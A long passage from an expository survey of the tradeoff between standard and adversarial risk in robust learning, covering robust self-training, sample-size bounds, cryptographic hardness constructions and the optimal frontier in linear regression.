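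If all features are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the two scales agree, and Raghunathan and colleagues proved that correct extra examples then never raise SR. They also don't raise it if the original and extra examples together determine every weight. In the example here, the extra examples raise SR once the second variance is more than three times the first.

They also showed that SR can increase a lot only if the true weight vector is much longer than the standard fit's. The staircase problem meets this condition because the true function has many bends and the standard fit has none.

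### Robust self-training

The obvious repair is to use the right scale when choosing among the predictors that fit. This scale depends only on how the inputs vary, so a learner can estimate it from inputs without labels. Robust self-training does this indirectly, in three steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large number of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train robustly on all the examples together.

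In the linear case, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a version with unlimited unlabelled inputs. It picks the weights whose predictions are closest on average to the standard model's, considering only weights that fit the labelled examples and whose predictions do not change under the permitted perturbations. In the example, the result is (10/11, 1/11), the point on the line nearest the origin on the stretched scale.

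Pythagoras' theorem explains why this cannot raise SR. On the stretched scale, the step from the standard fit to the nearest point on the line is perpendicular to the line, and the truth lies on the line. The standard fit's squared distance from the truth therefore equals the squared length of the step plus the squared remaining distance to the truth, here 1 = 10/11 + 1/11. The remaining distance gives the new SR, which is at most the old one. AR equals SR because the perturbations do not change the predictions. The same argument works for any number of features.

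The argument holds only if the true function satisfies every constraint exactly. Noisy labels violate this condition because the true function no longer fits the training examples. The argument also requires enough unlabelled inputs to determine how the features vary together. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data could eliminate the tradeoff completely in other settings.

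They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from a larger collection, ten times as many as in the labelled training set. The adversary had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Method | Unlabelled images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | none | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
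| Robust self-training, adversarial | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improve the standard and robust accuracy of both robust methods, which is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the loss in standard accuracy. But they also help standard training, so the fair comparison is with standard self-training. Adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them. The remaining loss could come from errors in the generated labels, from still having too few images, or from something unrelated to data.

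With a smaller budget of 2/255 and a smaller network, robust self-training appears to remove the entire loss in standard accuracy. Standard accuracy is 94.6% after standard training, 92.7% after adversarial training and 95.2% after robust self-training. Robust accuracy rises from 77.9% with adversarial training to 83.5% with robust self-training. The comparison with standard training somewhat favors robust self-training, because the standard network had no extra images.

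When the adversary could rotate pictures by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, robust training raised standard accuracy rather than lowering it. Training on the worst of ten random changes raised it from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### How many examples a low adversarial risk requires

A learner may also need more examples to reach a low AR than to reach a low SR. This can be true even if adversarial training does not reduce standard accuracy.

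*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that a single example is enough for a standard error below 1% when the data come from two equally common Gaussian classes. The centres are opposite points at distance √d from the origin, where d is the number of features, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner reverses the sign of the examples from class −1, averages all the examples, and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

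For instance, suppose there are d = 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 in class +1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5. One training example gives a very poor estimate of each feature's mean. But the errors largely cancel when the classifier adds up the evidence from all the features, so it classifies more than 99.99% of new inputs correctly.

An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.5 prevents this cancellation by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight, whether the weight reflects signal or noise. Most of the weight is noise, so the attack removes about twice as much evidence as the signal supplies, and robust accuracy is close to zero. Averaging ten examples reduces the noise in the weights enough to raise robust accuracy to about 99.6%.

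For budgets up to ¼, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error below 1%, unless the budget is so small that one example suffices. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning method can reach this error with many fewer examples. If the noise is at the upper end of their range, the centre is random, and the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected AR is nearly one half.

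In the proof, the learner has to estimate the centre from the examples. Given those examples, a new input from class +1 follows a Gaussian distribution around the estimated centre, and a new input from class −1 follows one around the opposite point. With few examples, every entry of the estimated centre is smaller than ε, so the adversary can subtract this centre from inputs of class +1 and add it to inputs of class −1. The learner then cannot tell the classes apart and can only guess.

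How much extra data robustness needs depends on the distribution and the model class. Schmidt and colleagues also studied features that are always +1 or −1 and only slightly more likely to agree with the class than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness. A classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 undoes any attack with a budget below 1, so one example is enough. A similar rounding step greatly reduced the data that networks needed for robustness on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

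They also trained networks on subsets of real data. On SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographed house numbers, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the earlier finding that, for some model classes, no finite number of examples guarantees low adversarial risk. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) describe a result of this kind by Omar Montasser and colleagues. It applies to methods that must return a member of the model class, but methods that may return other predictors can succeed.

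Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, found how fast the best method approaches the lowest possible AR for two equally common Gaussian classes. The answer depends on the separation r that remains between the two centres, in units of the noise, after the adversary has pulled them together as far as the budget allows. The lowest possible AR is Φ(−r/2), and the smallest worst-case excess over it is roughly

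e^(−r²/8) · d/n

Without an adversary, the same formula holds for SR with the original separation in place of r. Suppose the centres are 6 apart, the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the ℓ2 budget is 1, so the adversary reduces the separation to 4. Reaching the same excess then takes about e^2.5, or 12, times as many examples as without the adversary. This factor ranges from constant to exponential in d, depending on the separation and the budget.

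Such factors partly reflect the formula's measure of success. In this example, the lowest possible AR is 2.3% and the lowest possible SR is 0.13%, so the adversary raises the lowest possible risk 17-fold. As a fraction of the lowest possible risk, the excess is of order d/n with or without the adversary, apart from factors that grow slowly with the separation. Schmidt and colleagues found such a stark contrast because they set a fixed target of 1% error for classes very far apart. Without an adversary, a crude estimate of the centre meets that target easily, but an adversary removes most of the room for error in that estimate.

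The method that attains this rate estimates the centre and the covariance, calculates how the adversary would shift the classes, and uses the Bayes classifier for the shifted classes. Simple averaging does not attain this rate because, with more data, the average converges to the direction that is best without an attack. In simulations by Dan and colleagues, the excess AR of simple averaging levelled off above zero.

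None of these bounds explains why standard accuracy falls from 95.2% to 87.3%. In the case with 10,000 features, standard accuracy is nearly perfect with one training example and stays so with ten, so the shortage of data reduces only robustness. To explain a higher SR, we need a mechanism like the one in the staircase problem, where requiring robustness changes which function the learner picks.

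### Two experiments with opposite trends

Two groups measured how the loss of standard accuracy on real images changes as the training set grows, and they reported opposite trends. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved standard accuracy with few examples but reduced it with many. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank steadily as the training set grew from 1,250 images to all 50,000, and the researchers extrapolated that it would vanish with more images.

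The two groups agree that adversarial training improves standard accuracy on small MNIST training sets, but they disagree about the full set. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, Tsipras and colleagues measured a fall in standard accuracy from 99.3% to 97.4%. Raghunathan and her co-authors attribute this fall to training that had not converged. When they initialised the network's weights differently, adversarial training converged faster and the fall disappeared, at a similar robust accuracy of about 91%. Standard training was not sensitive to the initial weights. The fall in accuracy on MNIST therefore looks like an optimisation error, and it is not evidence for either a fundamental conflict or a shortage of data.

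The disagreement over CIFAR-10 is harder to resolve. The groups agree that adversarial training can help slightly when data are very scarce, as Raghunathan and her colleagues saw with about 100 images. They disagree about what happens as the training set grows towards 50,000 images, and their experiments differ in ways that could affect the results.

Tsipras and colleagues used a fairly narrow network and trained it only on perturbed images. Raghunathan and her co-authors used a wider type of network and budgets from 1/255 to 4/255. They checked that every network fitted its training images perfectly and that most also classified over 98% of them correctly under attack. In the 2020 version of the experiment, the training loss gave equal weight to unchanged and perturbed images, which by itself makes standard accuracy drop less. When Tsipras and colleagues mixed the two kinds of image instead,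 at a budget of 4/255, standard accuracy rose from 86.5% to 88.3% and robust accuracy fell from 57.8% to 55.6%.

Both trends are possible in theory, even when the loss eventually vanishes. Chen and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes under an ℓ∞ adversary, with a linear loss and a cap on the size of each weight. The standard learner gives every feature the largest allowed weight, with the same sign as the feature's average in the training data. The robust learner does this only if the average's absolute value exceeds ε, and otherwise ignores the feature.

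With very few examples, the averages are so noisy that most exceed the budget ε, and the two learners nearly agree. As data accumulate, the averages shrink towards the true mean μ, more of them fall below ε, and the robust learner discards useful features. If ε is smaller than μ, nearly all averages eventually exceed ε and the gap in standard loss closes. If ε is larger than μ, the robust learner eventually discards every feature and the gap keeps growing towards a limit. Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) proved in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* that, in this second case, the robust learner's standard loss also rises with more data beyond a certain sample size.

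The growing phase can last a long time. If all features have the same mean μ and noise σ, it continues at least until n reaches 2 ln(1/(1 − ε/μ)) · (σ/μ)². For σ = 20μ and a budget of ε = 0.9μ, that is about 1,800 examples. Someone who stopped at 1,000 would see the gap widen with every added example and might wrongly conclude that the conflict was fundamental.

The accuracy loss shrinks as the training set grows to 50,000 images, but this does not show that it would reach zero with more data. It may level off first, and at a budget of 2/255 it was still 1.9 points on the full training set. The extrapolation to zero also relies on budgets of at most 4/255, whereas the fall from 95.2% to 87.3% occurred at 8/255.

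Network size may also explain part of the disagreement. For each additional training image, adversarial training must fit a whole neighbourhood of inputs, while standard training fits only one point. A network too small for this would lose more standard accuracy as the data grow, even if a larger network would lose less. Raghunathan and colleagues ran into such a limit in their 2020 experiments, where the smaller network could fit the perturbed training images only at small budgets such as 2/255.

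## The view that the conflict comes from limited models or limited computation

A predictor that is both accurate and robust may exist, but training can miss it because the model class doesn't contain it or because no efficient method finds it. A richer model class would solve the first problem, while the second requires a better algorithm, which may not exist.

### Simple classifiers that cannot be robust

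*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) illustrates the first problem with a task in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n features independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, and the simple classifiers are the linear ones. A natural linear classifier adds up k of the features and outputs the sign of the sum.

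| Classifier | SR | AR |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 49% | 49% |
| Sum of 3 features | 48.5% | 86.7% |
| Sum of 101 features | 42% | over 99.99% |
| Sum of 40,000 features | 0.003% | practically 100% |
| Sum of 40,000 features, each first rounded to +1 or −1 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

A single feature is almost useless, but the adversary cannot flip it. In a sum of k features, the evidence for the correct label is only 0.02k on average, while the adversary can subtract 0.5k. Random noise of the same size does little harm to a long sum, because the changes mostly cancel. Rounding the features undoes the attack completely, but it makes the classifier nonlinear. Schmidt and colleagues used the same kind of data to show that rounding reduces the number of training examples needed, whereas here the linear classifiers fail even when the distribution is fully known.

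For sums of this kind, which give every feature a weight of 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved the inequality AR + SR^γ ≥ 1. The proof needs two bounds:

- On unchanged inputs, the sum is certainly wrong when all k features disagree with the label, so SR ≥ 0.49^k.
- Under attack, the sum stays right only if its evidence for the label exceeds εk. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent terms strays from its mean, the probability of this is at most e^(−k(ε − 0.02)²/2).

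Both bounds shrink exponentially in k, so the second is a fixed power γ of the first. Robust accuracy is therefore at most SR^γ. For ε = 0.5, γ is about 0.16, so a classifier with an SR of 1% has an AR of at least 52%. The actual AR is much higher, because an SR of 1% requires more than 13,000 features, which leaves practically no robust accuracy. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, the proof shows only that AR is at least about 11%.

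Rounding is a small addition to a linear classifier, and it works only because the features have two possible values. A second construction rules out such simple fixes. Let z be a random string of n bits, let g be a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string, and let the label be g(z). The input consists of z and one extra number, ε·g(z), which reveals the label. A classifier that reads the extra number has an SR of zero. An adversary with budget ε can erase that number, and then the classifier has to compute g(z) from z. If the value of g for each string is set by a coin toss, no program that runs in less than exponential time computes g much better than by guessing. A lookup table would have an AR of zero, but for n = 100 it would need about 10³⁰ entries.

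*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) makes this example withstand much larger attacks by storing z in an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so that the message can be recovered after a fixed share of the bits has been altered. The result needs no unproven assumption, but it needs a function g without any usable pattern. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely in nature and suggests a weaker version, in which g is merely too hard for networks of the size in use. If this were true of photographs, larger networks should face a smaller tradeoff. Larger networks would not help with two Gaussian classes that share the same spherical noise, because no classifier improves on the linear ones in that case.

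### How much conflict remains when every classifier is allowed

Morris and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, a class that contains every classifier. Let ρ₀ and ρ₁ be the densities of the two classes, each scaled by how common the class is. The Bayes boundary is where they are equal. The bounds on the distance between this boundary and that of the most robust classifier, of order √ε in general and ε for smooth boundaries, rest on these assumptions:

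- Both densities are continuous, their sum is positive everywhere, and near the Bayes boundary they change at a bounded rate.
- Near the boundary, the gap between ρ₀ and ρ₁ grows at least in proportion to the distance from it.
- The boundary may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes.

The proof compares the most robust classifier with a slightly altered one. Suppose the robust classifier's region for class 1 extends a distance D beyond the Bayes boundary, where class 0 is more common. The altered classifier reassigns a ball of radius r in that region, plus a margin of ε around it, to class 0. This makes class 0 inputs inside the ball safe from attack, but some class 1 inputs in the ball or within 2ε of it become vulnerable. These vulnerable inputs occupy at most (1 + 2ε/r)^d times the ball's volume, or roughly 1 + 2dε/r times.

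The cut therefore lowers AR if class 0's density advantage, which is at least proportional to D, exceeds a loss of order dε/r. No change can lower the AR of the most robust classifier, so D is at most of order dε/r. Near a corner, the ball needs a radius of order D to avoid the Bayes boundary, so D² is at most of order dε, which gives the √ε bound. Near a smooth boundary, a ball of fixed radius fits, so D is at most of order dε.

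A calculation suggests that √ε is the true rate for a right-angled corner in the plane. Rounding the corner by a length r shortens the boundary, which reduces AR by order εr. It also misclassifies an area of order r² in which the density gap is of order r, so it adds error of order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε.

The same assumptions determine what a shifted boundary costs in standard risk. Wherever a classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, it adds the gap |ρ₀ − ρ₁| to SR. The gap is zero on the Bayes boundary and at most Lt at distance t from it, for some constant L. If the boundary has area S and moves by at most h, the extra SR is at most about

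S · ∫₀^h L t dt = L S h²/2

If the whole boundary moves by h, the extra SR is also at least of order h², because the gap grows at least linearly. A shift of order √ε thus raises SR by at most order ε, and a shift of order ε raises it by order ε². These estimates count the errors inside a bounded region, since the theorem's constants depend on the region.

SR and AR can strictly conflict even when minimising one barely raises the other. In the example of Dobriban and colleagues with a 20% minority and centres at ±1, the thresholds that minimise SR and AR differ for every positive budget. At ε = 0.5, the most robust classifier loses 2.5 percentage points of standard accuracy. At ε = 0.05, the thresholds are 0.693 for SR and 0.730 for AR. The most robust classifier then loses about 0.01 points of standard accuracy, and the Bayes classifier's AR is within about 0.01 points of the minimum.

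The theorem's implications for photographs are less clear. For smooth boundaries, its constant grows in proportion to d. For a photograph with d = 3,072 values between 0 and 1 and a budget of ε = 0.03, dε is about 92, so the bound rules nothing out unless the remaining constant is very small.

The required sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. Morris and colleagues proved that the classifier with the lowest average worst-case loss on n examples obeys the same bounds with high probability if n is roughly ε^(−3d/2) for the √ε bound and slightly more than ε^(−2d) for the ε bound. With ten features and ε = 0.1, that means about 10¹⁵ and 10²⁰ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Fewer may be enough, but even getting one example in every ball of radius ε would take around 10¹⁰. Allowing every classifier therefore removes the approximation error but leaves a very large estimation error, unless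 the data have structure that the learner can exploit.

### Why a learner may have to leave its class

A smaller class does not always solve the data problem either. Learning theory measures the richness of a class by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. Without an adversary, a finite VC dimension guarantees that a learner with enough examples can choose the member with the fewest training errors and do nearly as well as the best member. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves that this guarantee fails for adversarial risk, even at VC dimension 1.

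A small version of the construction has 300 inputs that are far apart and all labeled +1. Each classifier in the class outputs −1 at 100 weak spots, each near a different input, and +1 everywhere else. The class has a classifier for every choice of 100 inputs, and no two classifiers share a weak spot.

Now suppose that the data come from only 200 of the inputs, chosen at random. One classifier has all its weak spots near the other 100 inputs, so its AR is zero. But a learner with 100 examples has seen at most 100 of the 200 inputs, and any classifier it picks has 100 weak spots. Even if none of these are near inputs in the training set, on average at least half are near unseen inputs among the 200, so the average AR is at least 25%. By combining infinitely many such classes, Montasser and colleagues obtained a single class for which no sample size is enough.

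In this example, a majority vote among any three of the classifiers solves the problem. The vote answers +1 everywhere, because at most one of the three is wrong at any point, but it does not belong to the class. A learning method is called improper if it may return a classifier outside the class, and Montasser and colleagues proved that an improper method succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every adversary. Their method trains robust classifiers on many small subsets of the data and combines them so that the majority is right on every permitted change to every training example. The number of examples it needs may grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but grows only polynomially for linear classifiers.

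Ordinary adversarial training is proper, meaning that it returns a member of the class it searches. The constructed class is bizarre, and nobody has shown that image networks behave like it. But it shows that a learner can fit the training set perfectly and robustly and still have a high AR on new inputs because it must return a member of the class. In that case, more examples may not help.

### Robust classifiers that no efficient method finds

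Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why classifiers are so easy to fool: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too many examples, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not found the right algorithm. They argued for the explanation based on computation and against the one based on the number of examples.

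Their argument against a shortage of examples assumes that the learner has a finite list of candidates, one of which is robust on the task at hand. The chance that a bad candidate looks robust on n examples falls exponentially with n, so a number of examples proportional to the logarithm of the list's length is enough to rule out all the bad ones. For the Gaussian classes of Schmidt and colleagues, the list has about 2^d entries, so order d examples suffice, but searching the list takes time exponential in d.

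To show that this computation time can be unavoidable, Bubeck and colleagues constructed two classes that differ along a few hidden, random directions of a high-dimensional space. Along each of these directions, the inputs lie in thin layers that alternate between the classes. In all other directions, the data are Gaussian noise. The low-order moments of the layers, such as the mean and variance, match those of Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the directions can separate the classes by a wide margin, but to anyone else both classes look like noise. A separate feature is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier can use this feature to reach an SR of zero, but an adversary with a budget above ρ can erase it.

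The hardness proof covers methods that learn only through statistical queries. Each query returns the average of a chosen function over the distribution, with a small error, and the method has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent, logistic regression and most other common methods fit this description. On the hidden-layer task, statistical-query methods need exponentially many queries to learn a robust classifier, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small.

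Methods outside this framework might still succeed, so later constructions rely on cryptography. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses two classes, random strings and strings from the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which does arithmetic modulo a product of two large primes. The quadratic residuosity assumption says that nobody can efficiently tell which numbers are squares in this arithmetic without knowing the primes. If it holds, the generator's output looks random to anyone who doesn't know them. A classifier with the primes built in can tell the classes apart, but no efficient learner can find it.

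Degwekar and colleagues noticed a gap in this result. The efficient classifier can recognise the generator's output only in its exact form, so after an attack it has to try every set of bits that the adversary may have changed. For 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to change three and about 3 × 10²³ ways to change ten. The classifier is efficient only against a constant number of changed bits. Doing better with the original construction seems to require progress on open questions in number theory, but adding an error-correcting code fixes the problem.

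Their own version needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nearly all cryptography relies on them. One can use them to build a pseudorandom function F, whose values look like coin tosses to anyone without a secret key. An input of class 0 is the bit 0 followed by an encoding of a random string x and the value F(x). An input of class 1 is the bit 1 followed by an encoding of x and the opposite of F(x). The first bit is therefore the label, but someone with the key can ignore it, decode the rest and check the value, even after an adversary has changed an eighth of all the bits. An n-bit key has 2ⁿ possible values, so on the order of n examples are enough to identify it.

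The two risks are in sharp conflict for any learner that has to be efficient. Let a be the probability that the learned classifier answers "class 1" when the first bit is 0, and b the probability that it answers "class 0" when the first bit is 1. These probabilities hardly depend on the rest of the input, because the learner cannot tell F(x) from its opposite. On unchanged inputs both answers are wrong, so SR = (a + b)/2. If the adversary flips the first bit, the same answers are right, and robust accuracy is at most (a + b)/2 as well. Hence, up to a negligible term,

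SR + AR ≥ 1

This is the same tradeoff as in the striped task of Zhang, Yu and colleagues, where it is fundamental. In the present task, the fundamental frontier is a single point at which both risks are practically zero. An experimenter limited to efficient methods would see identical curves in both tasks.

Degwekar and colleagues gave another example to address the possible objection that such a task is artificially hard because nobody can learn what the data look like. In this example, a learner can even generate convincing new inputs. Class 0 consists of the codewords of a random linear code, and class 1 consists of the same codewords with every bit flipped. Linear algebra separates the classes perfectly until the adversary flips a few random bits. The learner then faces learning parity with noise, the problem of solving linear equations when some of the right-hand sides are wrong. Learning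 with errors (LWE), the basis of much recent encryption, is a variant that uses larger numbers in place of bits. An efficient classifier with secret information about the code can withstand on the order of √m flipped bits in an m-bit input.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Later work has strengthened the evidence that the hidden-layer task is computationally hard. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, studied a close variant with evenly spaced layers. They proved that an efficient method for finding the hidden direction would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that researchers consider hard (a lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions). This answered a question that Bubeck and colleagues had left open, and it covers all efficient methods, not only those that use statistical queries. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) showed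 that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers.

The layers must not be too thin, though. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gives an efficient algorithm that recovers a hidden direction from 2d examples when the layers are exponentially thin in d. The algorithm looks for whole-number relations among individual examples, which averages cannot reveal. The layers of Bubeck and colleagues are much thicker, so the algorithm does not apply to them.

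In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by its Claude models, that weakens some lattice problems. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that it concerns structured lattices, including the variants Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. The algorithm is far from practical, since NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the quantum computer required would need more atoms than the observable universe contains. The robust-learning constructions use plain LWE and general lattices, which lack this structure. Anthropic's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), says that three companion papers increase the company's confidence in unstructured lattices. The hardness results for robust learning therefore stand. The weakest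 of the assumptions is quadratic residuosity, which would fail against a large quantum computer because it could find the primes.

### How far the constructions bear on natural data

All of these hard tasks combine a fragile feature that reveals the label with a puzzle that nobody can solve without a secret. Photographs may well contain fragile features, but the rest of a photograph is not encrypted, and people interpret it easily. Nakkiran, like Bubeck and colleagues, takes human vision as evidence that robust image classifiers exist, but this does not show that a training method can find one from labelled images. Bubeck and colleagues call hardness for natural distributions the most important open question for their thesis, and a difficult one, because there is no agreed mathematical description of natural images.

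Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that natural tasks have efficient robust classifiers that no efficient learner can find. They proved that any such task would yield a one-way function. The robust classifier separates the two classes even after the attack, so the distributions of attacked inputs must differ, yet no efficient learner can tell them apart. A one-way function can be built from such a pair of distributions. They argue that it would be very surprising if ordinary image recognition were a source of cryptography. Their optimistic interpretation is that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can also find one, though researchers have not yet worked out which algorithm.

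However, the proof assumes an extreme kind of hardness, in which a single efficient adversary reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Networks for CIFAR-10 perform well above guessing, so the theorem does not apply to their shortfall. The theorem also defines efficiency so coarsely that a method may count as efficient even if it takes a million times as long as standard training, which would make it impractical to run.

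A perfect robust fit to the CIFAR-10 training images does not rule out a computational barrier either. On the task with the secret key, a large network could achieve such a fit by memorising the examples, and it would still have to guess on new inputs under attack. The effect of additional data is more informative, because no feasible number of examples lifts an efficient learner above guessing on that task, whereas the extra images in robust self-training raised both standard and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Natural images therefore do not behave like the cryptographic tasks. Training may still return a somewhat worse network than the same images would allow, but none of these theorems quantifies the difference.

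## The best possible tradeoff in linear regression

The rival views differ on whether a standard method reaches the frontier once data are plentiful. Testing this requires a problem simple enough to compute both the frontier and the curve that the method reaches. Javanmard and colleagues did so for linear regression with normally distributed inputs. The frontier is easier to compute and needs only a little algebra.

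### What the adversary does

Each input x has p features, which are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is y = x·θ₀ + w, where θ₀ is the vector of true coefficients and w is normal noise with variance σ². A linear predictor with coefficients θ predicts x·θ. The loss is the squared error, and the adversary can perturb x by a vector of ℓ2 norm at most ε.

Let r = y − x·θ be the residual, the amount by which the prediction falls short of the label. A change δ to the input moves the prediction by δ·θ, so the residual becomes r − δ·θ. Only the part of δ that points along θ has any effect. The adversary therefore spends its whole budget in that direction, which moves the prediction by ε‖θ‖. It pushes the prediction down if it is already too low and up if it is already too high. The worst-case loss is

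(|r| + ε‖θ‖)²

For example, with ‖θ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, a residual of 2 grows to 2.5 and the loss rises from 4 to 6.25.

To get the two risks, we average over inputs and noise. The residual equals x·(θ₀ − θ) + w, which is normal with mean 0 and variance σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖². This variance is the standard risk. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. Multiplying out the square then gives

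SR(θ) = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖²

AR(θ) = SR(θ) + 2√(2/π) · ε‖θ‖ · √SR(θ) + ε²‖θ‖²

Suppose θ₀ has length 1, the noise variance is 1 and ε = 0.5. The true coefficients then have an SR of 1.00 and an AR of 2.05, so the attack roughly doubles the error. With 1,000 features, a typical input has a length of about 32, and the adversary moves it by only 0.5. The attack works because the adversary moves the input along θ₀, the only direction that affects the prediction. A random change of the same length would typically move the prediction by only about 0.016.

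*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* makes this contrast precise for the same regression problem. The extra risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√p, where p is the number of features, if a predictor has to withstand all but a fixed share of the possible changes, but it does not vanish if the predictor has to withstand every change.

### Why the best predictors are shrunken copies of the truth

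AR depends on θ only through its distance from θ₀ and its length. Among all vectors of a given length, the one closest to θ₀ points in the same direction as θ₀. Rotating any other vector to that direction lowers SR without changing the length, so it also lowers AR. Making the vector longer than θ₀ increases both the distance and the length, which raises both SR and AR. Every frontier point is therefore sθ₀ for some shrink factor s between 0 and 1.

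Shrinking θ weakens an attack, which moves the prediction by ε‖θ‖. Without an adversary, shrinking only increases the error, because it makes the predictions systematically too close to zero.

Javanmard and colleagues found the shrink factor that minimises λ·SR + AR for each weight λ. It is s = 1/(1 + γ), where γ solves

γ = (ε² + √(2/π) · εA) / (1 + λ + √(2/π) · ε/A)

and A is √SR divided by the length of sθ₀. Because A itself depends on γ, one has to solve the equation numerically. In the example with unit signal, unit noise and ε = 0.5, the frontier runs through these points:

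| Shrink factor s | SR | AR | Weight λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (lowest SR) | 1.00 | 2.05 | infinite |
| 0.90 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 4.9 |
| 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| 0.70 | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.7 |
| 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.77 | 0.2 |
| 0.52 (lowest AR) | 1.23 | 1.76 | 0 |

The weight is also the rate at which AR trades against SR at that point. At s = 0.80, a slight further shrinkage lowers AR by 1.7 times as much as it raises SR. The first tenth of shrinkage lowers AR by 0.11 and raises SR by only 0.01. The last step in the table raises SR by 0.07 and lowers AR by less than 0.01, so few people would want to go all the way to the most robust predictor.

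Shrinking below 0.52 raises both risks. Always predicting zero gives an SR and an AR of 2.00, which is slightly better under attack than the true coefficients, whose AR is 2.05. When the budget is about 0.89 or more, no linear predictor has a lower AR than always predicting zero.

### The part that noise plays

When labels are noisy, minimising SR conflicts with minimising AR for any nonzero perturbation budget. Shrinking the true coefficients θ₀ by a small fraction t raises SR by t²‖θ₀‖² but lowers AR roughly in proportion to t. The true coefficients therefore never minimise AR, and for small t the fall in AR exceeds the rise in SR.

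Without noise, the tradeoff disappears for small ε. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (Xing, Zhang and Cheng, 2020) measures errors against the noiseless value x·θ₀ instead of the label, so the true coefficients leave no residual for the adversary to enlarge. Shrinking them by a small fraction t creates residuals proportional to t, which increases the middle term of AR by about 2 × 0.80 × εt‖θ₀‖² and reduces the last term by about 2ε²t‖θ₀‖². The increase is larger than the reduction whenever ε is below 0.80, so up to that budget the true coefficients minimise both risks.

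The conflict between standard risk (SR) and adversarial risk (AR) grows quickly once ε exceeds 0.80. At ε = 1, with a true vector of length 1, the most robust vector is half the true one. It has an SR of 0.25 and an AR of 0.90, compared with 0 and 1 for the true vector. When ε is 1.25 or more, the most robust predictor always predicts zero.

One could argue for measuring errors against the noiseless value, because nobody can predict the noise. This choice doesn't change how predictors rank on standard risk, where noise adds the same σ² to each, but it does matter for adversarial risk, because the error added by an attack grows with the size of the residual, which includes the noise. Whether a small attack budget creates a conflict between the two risks can therefore depend on how one scores the predictions, even on the same data.

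### What "any algorithm" means here

The frontier limits only algorithms that return a linear predictor, because the minimisation is over θ alone. Javanmard and colleagues describe it more broadly, as a limit on any algorithm, regardless of its data and computing power. No function can have an SR below σ², so the low-SR end of the frontier also holds for nonlinear predictors. But a nonlinear function might have a lower AR than the best linear one.

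In the worked example, a nonlinear predictor can gain almost nothing over the best linear one. Suppose the adversary commits in advance to the attack that is worst for the vector with s = 0.52, and the learner knows this. The learner then does best by predicting the average label for each altered input. This predictor is slightly curved, and its squared error, calculated numerically, is less than 0.001 below 1.76. An adversary that can adapt to the learner's function does at least as much damage, so no function has an AR noticeably below 1.76. Considering only linear predictors is harmless here because the signal is linear, but it could matter a great deal for a curved signal.

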